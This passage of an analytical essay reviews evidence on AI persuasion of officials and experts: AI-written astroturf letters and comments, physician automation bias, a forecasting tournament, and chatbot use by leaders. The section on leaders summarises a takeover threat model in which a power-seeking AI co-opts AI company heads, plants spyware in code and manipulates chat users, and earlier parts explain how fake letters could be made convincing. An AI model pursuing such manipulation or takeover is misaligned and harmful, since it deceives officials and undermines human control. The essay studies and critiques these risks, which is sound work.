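Luck probably accounts for some of the difference too. If Bergan's 120 legislators were in two equal groups and about half supported the bill, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of 18 percentage points. Controlling for earlier votes can narrow that margin, but a statistically significant result from such a small study probably overstates the true effect. The Michigan result makes it less likely that there was no effect.

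### Information that legislators never opened

In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2020), 2,346 state legislators received invitations to a website showing what their constituents thought about policy. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11 percent opened the information in the first study and 2.3 percent in the second. Those who opened it were no better at estimating their constituents' opinions afterwards.

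The low number of visits is a firmer result than the failure to learn. In *Is it accurate to say, "Politicians Don't Actually Care What Voters Want"?* (2020), the economist Jonathan Weinstein objected that only 55 legislators completed every stage of the study, and that a null result can have many causes. Kalla and Porter replied that their study could detect a reduction of 7 points in an average error of 18. That is nearly two fifths of the error, so the study could have missed a reduction of a quarter.

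Delivery may largely explain the difference from New Mexico. Butler and Nickerson sent each legislator results about proposals that were coming up for a vote. Kalla and Porter asked legislators to log in to an unfamiliar website covering a range of policies. Legislators may have ignored another email from strangers, as most voters ignore campaign chatbots. By contrast, more than a third of the invited Brazilian mayors attended their briefing.

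Donating money can make it easier to get an official's attention. In an experiment that Magee describes, Kalla and David Broockman worked with an advocacy group that requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. Senior policymakers were three to four times more likely to be available when the email described the visitors as local donors instead of local constituents. A company that wants an official to hear an AI-written case could therefore send a donor to present it.

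### Misleading officials about what voters want

These experiments suggest that AI can influence officials in a second way, besides changing what they think of a policy. Fake messages from voters can change what an official thinks the public wants, so she may vote for a bill she still dislikes. Subject knowledge might protect an expert from a bad argument, but it is little help here, because knowing a lot about air pollution doesn't help a regulator judge whether a letter from a resident is real.

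In a small district, a few fake letters could mislead a legislator about what constituents think. Suppose 3,000 constituents are evenly divided on a bill and four of them write, two on each side. Four fake letters against the bill would make the mail look three to one against it. A congressional office receives more messages. Writing Your Representatives cites an estimate of 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, so a campaign might need hundreds of letters, which a language model can write for very little money.

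AI-written letters could influence legislators who never read them. A former congressman recalls in The New Republic that his briefing memos before a vote usually included a count of constituents' emails and calls. Such a count leaves out most of the local clues that made some legislators suspicious of GPT-3's letters.

Sending more letters may not help, however. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that volume stopped being informative once an extra email cost almost nothing to send. In its survey of state legislators, the number of messages had no effect on responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones. That fits the Michigan experiment, in which 65 calls worked no better than 22. A careful deceiver would therefore try to make a few letters look trustworthy.

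Bergan and two colleagues asked local officials to judge a hypothetical email about the minimum wage. When the writer disagreed with them, officials rated the writer as less informed, less sincere and less representative of the community, and were more likely to think the email was a form letter. If the writer summarised and cited a study, officials were more likely to think the writer understood the issue, and they did not rate the writer lower on anything else. Language models are well suited to adding this kind of evidence because they can find and summarise a study in seconds, a task that takes a citizen an hour or so.

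AI can also prompt real constituents to write letters. The British chatbots raised petition signing by almost 20 points, and people signed with their own names. A campaign could have a chatbot talk to voters in one district and then offer to connect them to their legislator, as the consulting firm did in Michigan. The messages would come from real constituents, so legislators would have no fakes to detect. In this case, the experiments on the public are directly relevant to officials, even if officials themselves are hard to persuade.

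### Comments in residents' names

Campaigns to fake public opinion predate chatbots. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. According to Fortune (2021), an industry group spent $4.2 million generating more than 8.5 million fake comments, about 50 cents each, and half a million fake letters also went to Congress. Repeated wording made the campaign easy to detect. Brookings reports that only 6 percent of the 21.7 million comments the FCC received were unique. A language model can avoid this repetition by wording every comment differently.

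Internal documents cited by Fortune show that the campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. So fake comments can be useful even when they don't fool officials, because an official who already supports a policy can point to them as a reason for adopting it.

The most serious recent allegation comes from Southern California, where the regional air regulator in June 2025 rejected rules that would have encouraged a switch from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that the regulator had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. A Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised in CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026), traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered advocacy tools. The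 regulator contacted 172 of the supposed commenters, and of the five who replied, three knew nothing about the comments in their names. CiviClick disputes the allegations.

Three out of five is enough to justify an investigation, but it is weak evidence about the other 20,000 comments. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of false comments could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. It is also unclear how much of the text AI wrote, since a platform can use AI for other tasks, such as choosing whom to contact. No one knows whether the comments changed the result. The board voted 7 to 5, so two members changing sides would have reversed it, but the board also heard from industry, staff and environmental groups.

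A smaller case comes from the San Francisco Bay Area. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation Into AI Campaign That Used Residents' Identities* (2026) describes emails that a coalition backed by a business group whose members include oil companies sent to the local air regulator through Speak4, another AI-powered platform. An opinion piece on ArcaMax, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, says there were dozens of comments and that ten residents denied sending the ones in their names. Both accounts come from critics of the campaign.

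In July 2026, New Mexico's attorney general opened an investigation into letters supporting an air quality permit for a data centre that Oracle and OpenAI are building. KANW (2026) reports that residents of three cities said someone had used their names and email addresses without their knowledge. That would be fraud whether or not AI wrote the letters.

The evidence in all three cases is stronger for the misuse of names than for AI authorship. Stolen names also make such letters hard to catch. Some legislators in the Cornell experiment recognised fakes because they didn't know the supposed writer, but that check doesn't catch a letter using a real resident's name. The most reliable check is to ask the resident, which is practical for three emails but not for 20,000, particularly if few answer.

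Officials could protect themselves by giving all written messages less weight, but they would then also discount messages from real constituents. Kreps and Kriner suggest relying more on town meetings and district polls. Meetings are hard to fake, although they mostly attract people with strong views. Polls cover a wider range of constituents, but when Kalla and Porter offered legislators free information about their constituents' opinions, about nine in ten never looked at it.

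## Experts: physicians with AI advice and a forecasting tournament

Experts who consult an AI system have asked for its advice, whereas legislators can ignore letters from strangers. How well expertise protects against persuasion seems to depend on the question. Physicians quite often accept a wrong AI answer about a case they have only just read. By contrast, when specialists and skilled forecasters spent four months of 2022 debating the risk of human extinction, most changed their views little.

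### Faulty advice on a diagnosis

The most direct trial with a language model took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan to measure how far physicians defer to ChatGPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore the model's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

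Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received partly faulty advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with partly faulty advice.

These averages include three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, physicians still got the top diagnosis right in about 62 percent of the cases with planted errors, although the errors hurt their accuracy.

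The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every physician had taken the course. It also had no group working without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Physicians might have scored 62 percent on those three cases with no advice.

Other experiments suggest that bad AI advice makes health professionals less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy below baseline. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, even when the system displayed a visual explanation of its reasoning.

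Physicians can also ignore good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

### Accepting an answer and being argued into it

Automation bias, first described in aviation research, is accepting a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. It differs from being persuaded by an argument. Suppose a doctor who is running late accepts an AI system's diagnosis of pneumonia. She hasn't changed her mind about how to tell pneumonia from a blood clot in the lung; she just hasn't used that knowledge. If a colleague had persuaded her to tell them apart in a new way, she might apply it to later patients as well. Her expertise should help her judge the colleague's argument because it supplies objections, but it can't help her catch an error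 in a recommendation she doesn't examine.

It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, came closer to telling than most by asking physicians to assess the evidence. The 46 physicians, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering alone, they saw an AI system's answer and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then revise their own.

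Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, though some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question twice. The table covers the 219 cases in which the physician and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right.

| | AI right, physician wrong | AI wrong, physician right |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 171 | 48 |
| Physician's final answer was correct | 110 (64%) | 31 (65%) |
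| Same, if a cited passage seemed to support the AI | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Same, if no passage seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians accepted correct advice much more often than they gave up a correct answer, so they were not deferring blindly. They were right in 141 of the 219 cases and would have been right in 171 if they had always followed the AI, so on average they trusted it too little. An expert who becomes more sceptical of AI may make fewer errors by following wrong advice but more by rejecting correct advice.

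Physicians abandoned 17 correct answers for an AI's wrong ones, and in 15 of those cases they thought a cited passage supported the AI's answer. In those 15 cases, the physicians had checked the advice and the evidence misled them, which is closer to persuasion than to automation bias. This suggests that a source that looks relevant can mislead even an expert who checks it.

This finding rests on only 48 cases, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those already inclined to agree with it may have rated the passages more favorably.

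### Experience helps, up to a point

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that offers the clearest comparison by level of experience. It did not use a language model. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

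| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong AI suggestions lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points among the least experienced readers and 37 among the most experienced. The drop was about two fifths smaller for the most experienced readers, but they still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. Each group had perhaps nine radiologists, so the size of the benefit from experience is uncertain.

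Expertise seems to make physicians less likely to follow wrong AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, more advanced training reduced the odds of automation bias by about 90%, although only 20 residents took part. The pattern is similar but weaker in the general public, where AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

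The protection seems to come from skill at the specific task rather than from general expertise. A senior official who moves from transport to health at the same rank may be more like the inexperienced radiologists when she works on her first hospital budget.

The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the readers a good reason to trust the system. Errors were planted in 12 of 40 cases in one experiment and three of six in another. A deployed system would probably make errors far less often, so these experiments overstate how much harm ordinary mistakes would do. They are more informative about deliberate deception by a system that an expert has already learned to trust.

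### Four months of argument about extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how experts respond to sustained argument. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. According to Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events a year or two ahead. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change.

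Participants began by giving their forecasts privately. They then discussed them in teams of their own kind, joined mixed teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally reviewed other teams' forecasts. They wrote more than five million words explaining their views. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, published an interview with the institute's research director, who described the rewards:

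- Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.
- The institute set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-term forecasts.
- For questions about 2100, where nobody can wait for the answer, it rewarded people for predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say.

Participants therefore had a reason to argue well and understand the other side, but no direct reward for changing their own estimate of extinction risk. The institute's main results on extinction use unpaid forecasts.

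The organisers had expected the groups to converge, but Morris writes that they disagreed nearly as much at the end on the questions that had divided them most. In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people it chose because they disagreed strongly about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 concerned participants and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks on background reading, online discussion and video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

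The table shows each group's median estimate of the risk from AI by 2100. The tournament estimates cover human extinction, while those from the later project also include a permanent collapse of civilisation. The last two columns show how much of the original gap each group's movement would have closed by itself. On the ratio measure, a fall from 6 to 3 percent counts the same as a fall from 2 to 1 percent.

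| Group | Start | End | Gap closed, in points | Gap closed, as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament: AI experts | 6% | 3% | 55% | 28% |
| Tournament: superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% | none (moved away) | none (moved away) |
| Later project: concerned | 25% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Later project: sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | under 0.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median halved. Measured in points, it moved more than halfway to the superforecasters' median, a larger step than Brazilian officials typically took towards a research result. Karger nevertheless told Rodriguez that there was not much convergence, and he was probably right to be cautious. The experts may have been reacting to news about AI safety rather than to the superforecasters. They also dropped out much more often, at a rate of 51 percent compared with 19 percent for superforecasters, according to a comment under the Forecasting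 Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. If the first median includes people who later left, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

The later project has less of this ambiguity, and its participants changed their forecasts less. Even there, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Neither project had a control group that gave forecasts without debating, so neither can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of passing time.

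### Why so few people moved

Several participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the details had faded, and another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complex subjects. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, complained that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account of one success. A teammate could not see how an AI could understand causes, so McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes. The teammate began to think the problem might be solvable, though he probably had other doubts they never discussed.

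The later project addressed many of these complaints. It focused on one subject, included video calls and asked participants to identify the questions their disagreement depended on. By the end they could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle. Poor format may explain some of the stalemate in 2022, but participants in the later project still did not reach agreement.

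Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they won't be proved wrong any time soon. They point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long term. This evidence fits the explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only after several decades.

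Starting assumptions also mattered. The sceptics in the later project generally assumed that the world changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. An argument that relies on one of these assumptions does little to persuade someone who starts from the other.

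The sceptics said they would raise their estimate, from a median of 0.1 percent to 1 percent, if an independent evaluator found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both groups also said it would be informative to see whether their own peers changed their minds. A demonstration, or winning over a respected colleague, might therefore do more to persuade a settled expert than further argument.

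### Whether they were right to stand firm

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated the cost of green hydrogen, and both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given an 8.6 percent chance of this happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7 percent.

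On those questions, superforecasters would have been more accurate if they had moved their forecasts towards the experts'. More generally, the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, so participants lost accuracy by giving too little weight to each other's forecasts.

That lesson may not apply to forecasts of extinction risk. Short-term accuracy barely correlated with participants' views on long-term risk, so the results don't show which side should have changed its view. Early surprises also seem to have led few forecasters to reconsider. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute contacted some of them again in May 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their estimates.

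### A routine judgement and a settled view

Both the physicians and the forecasters were skilled. In the dermatology study, physicians abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one about a third of the time. The forecasters spent far longer on the opposing case, but the sceptics in the later project ended within 0.02 points of where they began.

The most likely reason is that the physicians had less at stake in their opinions than the tournament's experts did. A physician reading about an unfamiliar patient has held her view for perhaps two minutes and loses nothing by changing it. A specialist on AI risk may have built a career on hers, and it is tied to many other beliefs. The physician's question is also easier to settle, because a guideline may contain the right answer, while nobody can look up the probability of extinction. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters gave virtually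 identical forecasts of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a long historical record.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because the physicians heard from an AI and the forecasters heard from other people, in a tournament that ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. A current chatbot could answer each of the forecasters' objections within seconds, which might have changed their views more. No experiment has given the same experts both AI advice on a routine judgement and AI arguments against a view they have long held.

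If the contrast is real, someone could influence a settled view without challenging it. A regulator who has always doubted that a chemical is dangerous may resist every argument about it, yet let an assistant decide which of 400 incident reports she reads. Her opinion would then depend on evidence the assistant selected.

### Judges and soldiers

Evidence from other professions suggests that people may not defer much to AI even when a task is routine. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of a study that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an AI system used to choose targets. The researchers found strong evidence that participants were reluctant to rely on the algorithm, the opposite of the automation bias commonly feared with such systems. They were most reluctant when an attack risked high collateral damage. Choosing targets is part of a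 soldier's job, as diagnosis is part of a doctor's, so the stakes seem to matter as well as familiarity with the task.

Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the reluctance. That may be good or bad, depending on whether the recommendations are sound. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

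Judges in Virginia fall somewhere in between. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research on more than 50,000 convictions in which software scored each offender's risk of reoffending and recommended alternatives to prison for those at low risk. The recommendations made low-risk offenders 16 percent more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. Because these were real sentences, they are better evidence of behaviour than answers about written cases. Judges often kept to their own judgement, although some would have chosen probation without the software. The software gave a score but did not argue, so the study offers little evidence of how judges would respond to a chatbot that did.

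Whether officials use such a chatbot depends partly on how their institution introduces it. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with Pakistan's judiciary to randomly assign 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts to three groups. One group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Judges trained to use the assistant were more likely to adopt it.

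## When the audience is a handful of leaders

A president who follows bad advice from an AI assistant can start a war, while a trial judge who does so harms the people in one case, and a higher court can correct the mistake. Because a few leaders have so much more power than anyone else, an AI with only a modest edge in persuasion might achieve more by persuading them than by shifting the opinions of millions of voters.

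### Why one leader might be enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* applies this argument to a future AI that is smarter than people and wants power. Lenin and Bonaparte both took control of a country, so the essay argues that an AI could do the same by helping a suitable person. It could start by backing many candidates, then concentrate on those who made progress and wait for a crisis, perhaps one that AI had caused by putting people out of work.

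The essay describes the heads of AI companies as the obvious first targets. They usually expect AI to turn out well, and people tend to think highly of things they helped create. Their companies would also be very useful to such an AI. Programmers everywhere use the companies' models to write code, so an AI in control could hide spyware in other firms' software. It could also reach almost a billion people through chat.

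The essay gives little evidence for this. It names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but its argument that they would be easy to persuade is based on impressions of their characters. If executives are easy to convince that their AI is safe because they are already inclined to believe it, persuasion may also change little, since they would probably have released the AI anyway. Persuasion would matter most with an executive who was nearly undecided about a particular step, such as giving a model more access to the company's own systems.

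One commenter on the essay expects superhuman persuasion to arrive long after superhuman mathematics, because evolution has already made people good at persuasion, which helped our ancestors survive and have children. Chatbots now out-persuade champion debaters in text conversations with strangers, which weakens this argument. But changing a stranger's view of the pension age is much easier than getting a chief executive to act against her company's interests.

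In milder versions of the argument, the persuader would be whoever owns the chatbot or has tampered with it, rather than an AI with plans of its own. In an October 2026 letter, the Democratic congressmen Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia warned that President Trump's use of chatbots "exposes the country to malign influence from unknown and unaccountable third parties", according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI companies could tilt a dispute by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

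### What an average effect means for one person

No experiment can show exactly how much a message changed a particular person's views, because nobody can both hear it and not hear it. The same average effect can come from everyone changing their views a little or from a few people changing theirs a lot, and when the audience is a single leader, that difference can decide the outcome.

Suppose a message raises support for a project by an average of ten points on a 100-point scale. A minister starts at 25 and will approve the project only if she ends above 50. If everyone moves by ten points, she ends at 35 and still refuses. If one person in five moves by fifty points and the rest don't move, she has a 20 percent chance of ending at 75 and approving it. The average effect in an experiment on thousands of citizens would be the same in both cases.

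The published results only hint at which is closer to the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was clearly more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 subgroups of participants they examined, so its advantage doesn't come from one unusual group. But a subgroup's average can hide individual differences just as the overall average can. The essay on leaders cites people with "AI psychosis", some of whom have ruined their lives under a chatbot's influence. These cases suggest that AI can influence a few people very strongly, though the essay says these people are probably more mentally ill than average.

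Someone trying to persuade leaders can also make choices that experimenters deliberately give up, such as picking the most receptive leader, making the case just before the decision and trying again after a failure.

How much repeated attempts help depends on why an average is low. With *n* independent attempts that each have a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

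If a message has a 5 percent chance of persuading anyone on any given day, twenty attempts on the same leader succeed about 64 percent of the time. But the 5 percent might mean that one leader in twenty is persuadable and the others never are. Then twenty attempts on one leader still have only a 5 percent chance of success, while approaching twenty different leaders gives a 64 percent chance that at least one is persuadable. The essay's idea of backing many candidates therefore makes sense even if most leaders are immovable, but only when any one of the twenty will do. It doesn't help a persuader who needs a particular leader, such as the president of the United States.

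### A committee of nine

Small groups make many important decisions. In a hypothetical example, a nine-member committee stands 5–4 against a proposal. Each of the five opponents has a 5 percent chance of switching, independently of the others, and the four supporters don't change their votes. One switch is enough to reverse the result. The chance that none of the five switches is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, so the chance of a reversal is about 23 percent. If a single leader with the same 5 percent chance of switching made the decision, the chance of a reversal would be only 5 percent, because the persuader would have one opportunity instead of five.

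If the committee stands 7–2 against, three members must switch to reverse the decision. The chance of no switches is 69.8 percent, of exactly one 25.7 percent, and of exactly two 4.1 percent, so the chance of a reversal is about 0.4 percent. That is about sixty times less likely than before, although the members are just as persuadable.

A more persuasive speaker increases the chance of reversing a vote by a larger factor when the majority is larger. If each majority member's chance of switching doubles from 5 to 10 percent, the chance of reversing a 5–4 vote rises from 23 to 41 percent, which is less than double. The chance of reversing a 7–2 vote rises from 0.4 to 2.6 percent, which is nearly seven times as high, though still small.

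These figures assume that each member decides separately. Members of real committees talk to each other and often share staff. Suppose one clerk uses an AI tool to prepare briefings for all nine members. In nine meetings out of ten, the briefing changes nobody's mind. In the tenth, it makes such a good case for the proposal that each opponent has a 50 percent chance of switching. Each opponent's overall chance of switching is still 5 percent, but the chances of a reversal are very different. The last column shows the extreme case, in which either all the opponents switch or none do.

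| Vote against the proposal | Switches needed | Members decide separately | Members share a briefing | Opponents always move together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 1 of 5 | 23% | 10% | 5% |
| 6–3 | 2 of 6 | 3% | 9% | 5% |
| 7–2 | 3 of 7 | 0.4% | 8% | 5% |

When committee members share a briefing, a close vote is less likely to flip because the persuader no longer has five separate chances to change someone's mind, but a 7–2 vote is about twenty times more likely to flip. A large majority protects a decision mainly when its members reach their views separately. If they all follow one source, the committee is no harder to sway than one person. Shared staff can also protect a committee, since a clerk who spots a slant in the briefing can remove it before any member reads it.

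AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes how many officials in a ministry could put similar questions to chatbots, get similar answers and mistake the result for a consensus. Shared tools are already common. The US Senate allows its members to use ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for official work, and a memo quoted in Market Realist's *US Senate members can now use ChatGPT and other AI tools* says Copilot can help with briefing material.

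But members who use the same tool won't necessarily get the same answer. AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems, had an AI model answer two invented emails about AI regulation. One was from the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and favoured strict rules. The other was from the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, and expressed concern about their cost. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model's answer was strong regulation for Esken's office and caution for Merz's, with medium confidence each time.

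This was a small test, and AlgorithmWatch found that similar changes did not always reverse the answer. The emails also stated different concerns, so the politicians' names may not have caused the reversal. Still, an assistant that agrees with whoever is asking would keep a committee divided and make the opponents less likely to switch sides.

### Which leaders ask chatbots for advice

Surveys show many people around leaders use AI. In early 2026, the consulting firm Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), about six in ten used AI at least once a day, and 27 percent said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. They used it most for background research (42 percent) and for writing and editing (40 percent).

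The 27 percent is the most relevant figure here, because someone can use AI to edit a memo without taking its advice. But it doesn't show how many leaders consult AI. Axios' newsletter *AI+ Government* describes the same respondents as senior staffers, and Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* says they also included "key opinion formers". And a person who says AI informs her view may have learned something from it without changing her position.

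AI use has also risen in state legislatures. A survey reported by The Economist (2026) found that 44 percent of state legislative staff used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20 percent in 2024. In the federal executive branch, use is growing but remains concentrated in a handful of large agencies, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). In Lithuania, ten of the fifteen members of the government, including the defence and finance ministers, told the broadcaster LRT that they use AI tools in their work, according to Ground News' *Ten cabinet members use artificial intelligence tools in their work*.

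Individual cases show more about what politicians ask chatbots. Some involve only drafting. The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026) reports that staff of Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida congresswoman, accidentally left text written by Claude in the summary of an amendment to a defence bill. Other politicians use chatbots to learn about a subject. Senator Tommy Tuberville consults ChatGPT on long drives about issues such as Medicare and Medicaid, the American health programmes for older and poorer people. What he learns could affect how he votes, even though it isn't advice on a vote.

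A few leaders say they use chatbots for something closer to advice. Euronews (2025) reports that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper he often uses ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He asks what others have done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, mainly Claude. He gives the chatbot his unsorted thoughts, asks it to structure them and add two or three ideas, and repeats this four or five times.

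But when AlgorithmWatch requested the minister's prompts, the ministry replied that Wildberger had not used any chatbots in his role as minister. Both statements could be true if the ministry doesn't count thinking aloud as official work, but the ideas he develops this way presumably affect how he runs the ministry. Official answers may therefore understate how often leaders consult AI.

Press reports can also overstate how much leaders use AI. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) says that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, used ChatGPT for policy advice. The released list of his questions contained seven, including one about the definition of digital inclusion and one about which podcasts to appear on. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, do not use chatbots in their ministerial work. Kendall may still receive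 AI output through her officials. The British government used an AI tool called Consult to analyse more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, so what ministers learn about public opinion may depend partly on an AI's summary.

None of these surveys and cases covers chief executives, the essay's main targets. According to the essay, Altman has publicly expressed interest in delegating to an AI chief executive. That suggests he is willing to trust AI with decisions, but it is not evidence that he takes its advice now.

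### Use without proof of influence

The case with the highest stakes concerns Venezuela. In December 2025, Trump spent hours questioning Grok in the Oval Office with Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot. TIME magazine first reported this, and IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026) summarises the story. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present said Grok answered that many would probably celebrate, and that Trump came away thinking it was "ingenious". American forces captured Maduro the following month, and many Venezuelans did celebrate.

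This is good evidence that a president consulted a chatbot about a military decision, but weak evidence that the answer affected it. The United States had already imposed a naval blockade and designated Maduro's government a terrorist organisation. Grok's answer supported the existing direction of policy, so Trump might have given the order without it. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reports that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. To show influence, investigators would need to know what Trump intended before he asked and whether the plan changed afterwards. Musk was also in the room, so he might have caused any change.

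The successful forecast may affect later decisions more than this one, because it gave Trump a reason to trust Grok next time.

AlgorithmWatch also discusses the American tariffs of April 2025. Observers worked out the formula behind them and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits, along with warnings that it was far too simple. AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove a chatbot was the source. A human adviser could also have come up with a formula that simple.

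After South Korean President Lee Jae Myung faced criticism for inviting the heads of two investigative agencies to Cabinet meetings, he posted an answer from the chatbot Gemini that supported his position. His office said he had used it to check legal facts, not to make a decision. If he had already made up his mind, the answer gave him an argument to use against his critics but didn't persuade him.

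### Aides, rivals and the law

The most common reply to the argument about leaders is that they rarely act alone. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of a debate with someone who held that people adapt to new tricks and that rivals push back when anyone gains too much power. It answers that Stalin also faced constraints and still built an atomic bomb. But Stalin had removed most of his rivals by then, while courts, boards or colleagues can still overrule most presidents and chief executives.

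Aides can check a chatbot's claims, and leaders may need them to. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whether participants thought a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. An aide with an hour to look up sources should do better. But aides provide little protection if they check one chatbot's answer with another, and automation bias affects them too. Some politicians have hardly any aides. Nick Hoheisel, a Republican in the Kansas House, told The Economist that legislators have a heavy workload and no staff to help.

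Leaders can also bypass their staff. The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions* reports that Lee said, before taking office, that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis. Tuberville consults ChatGPT alone in his car, with nobody there to correct it.

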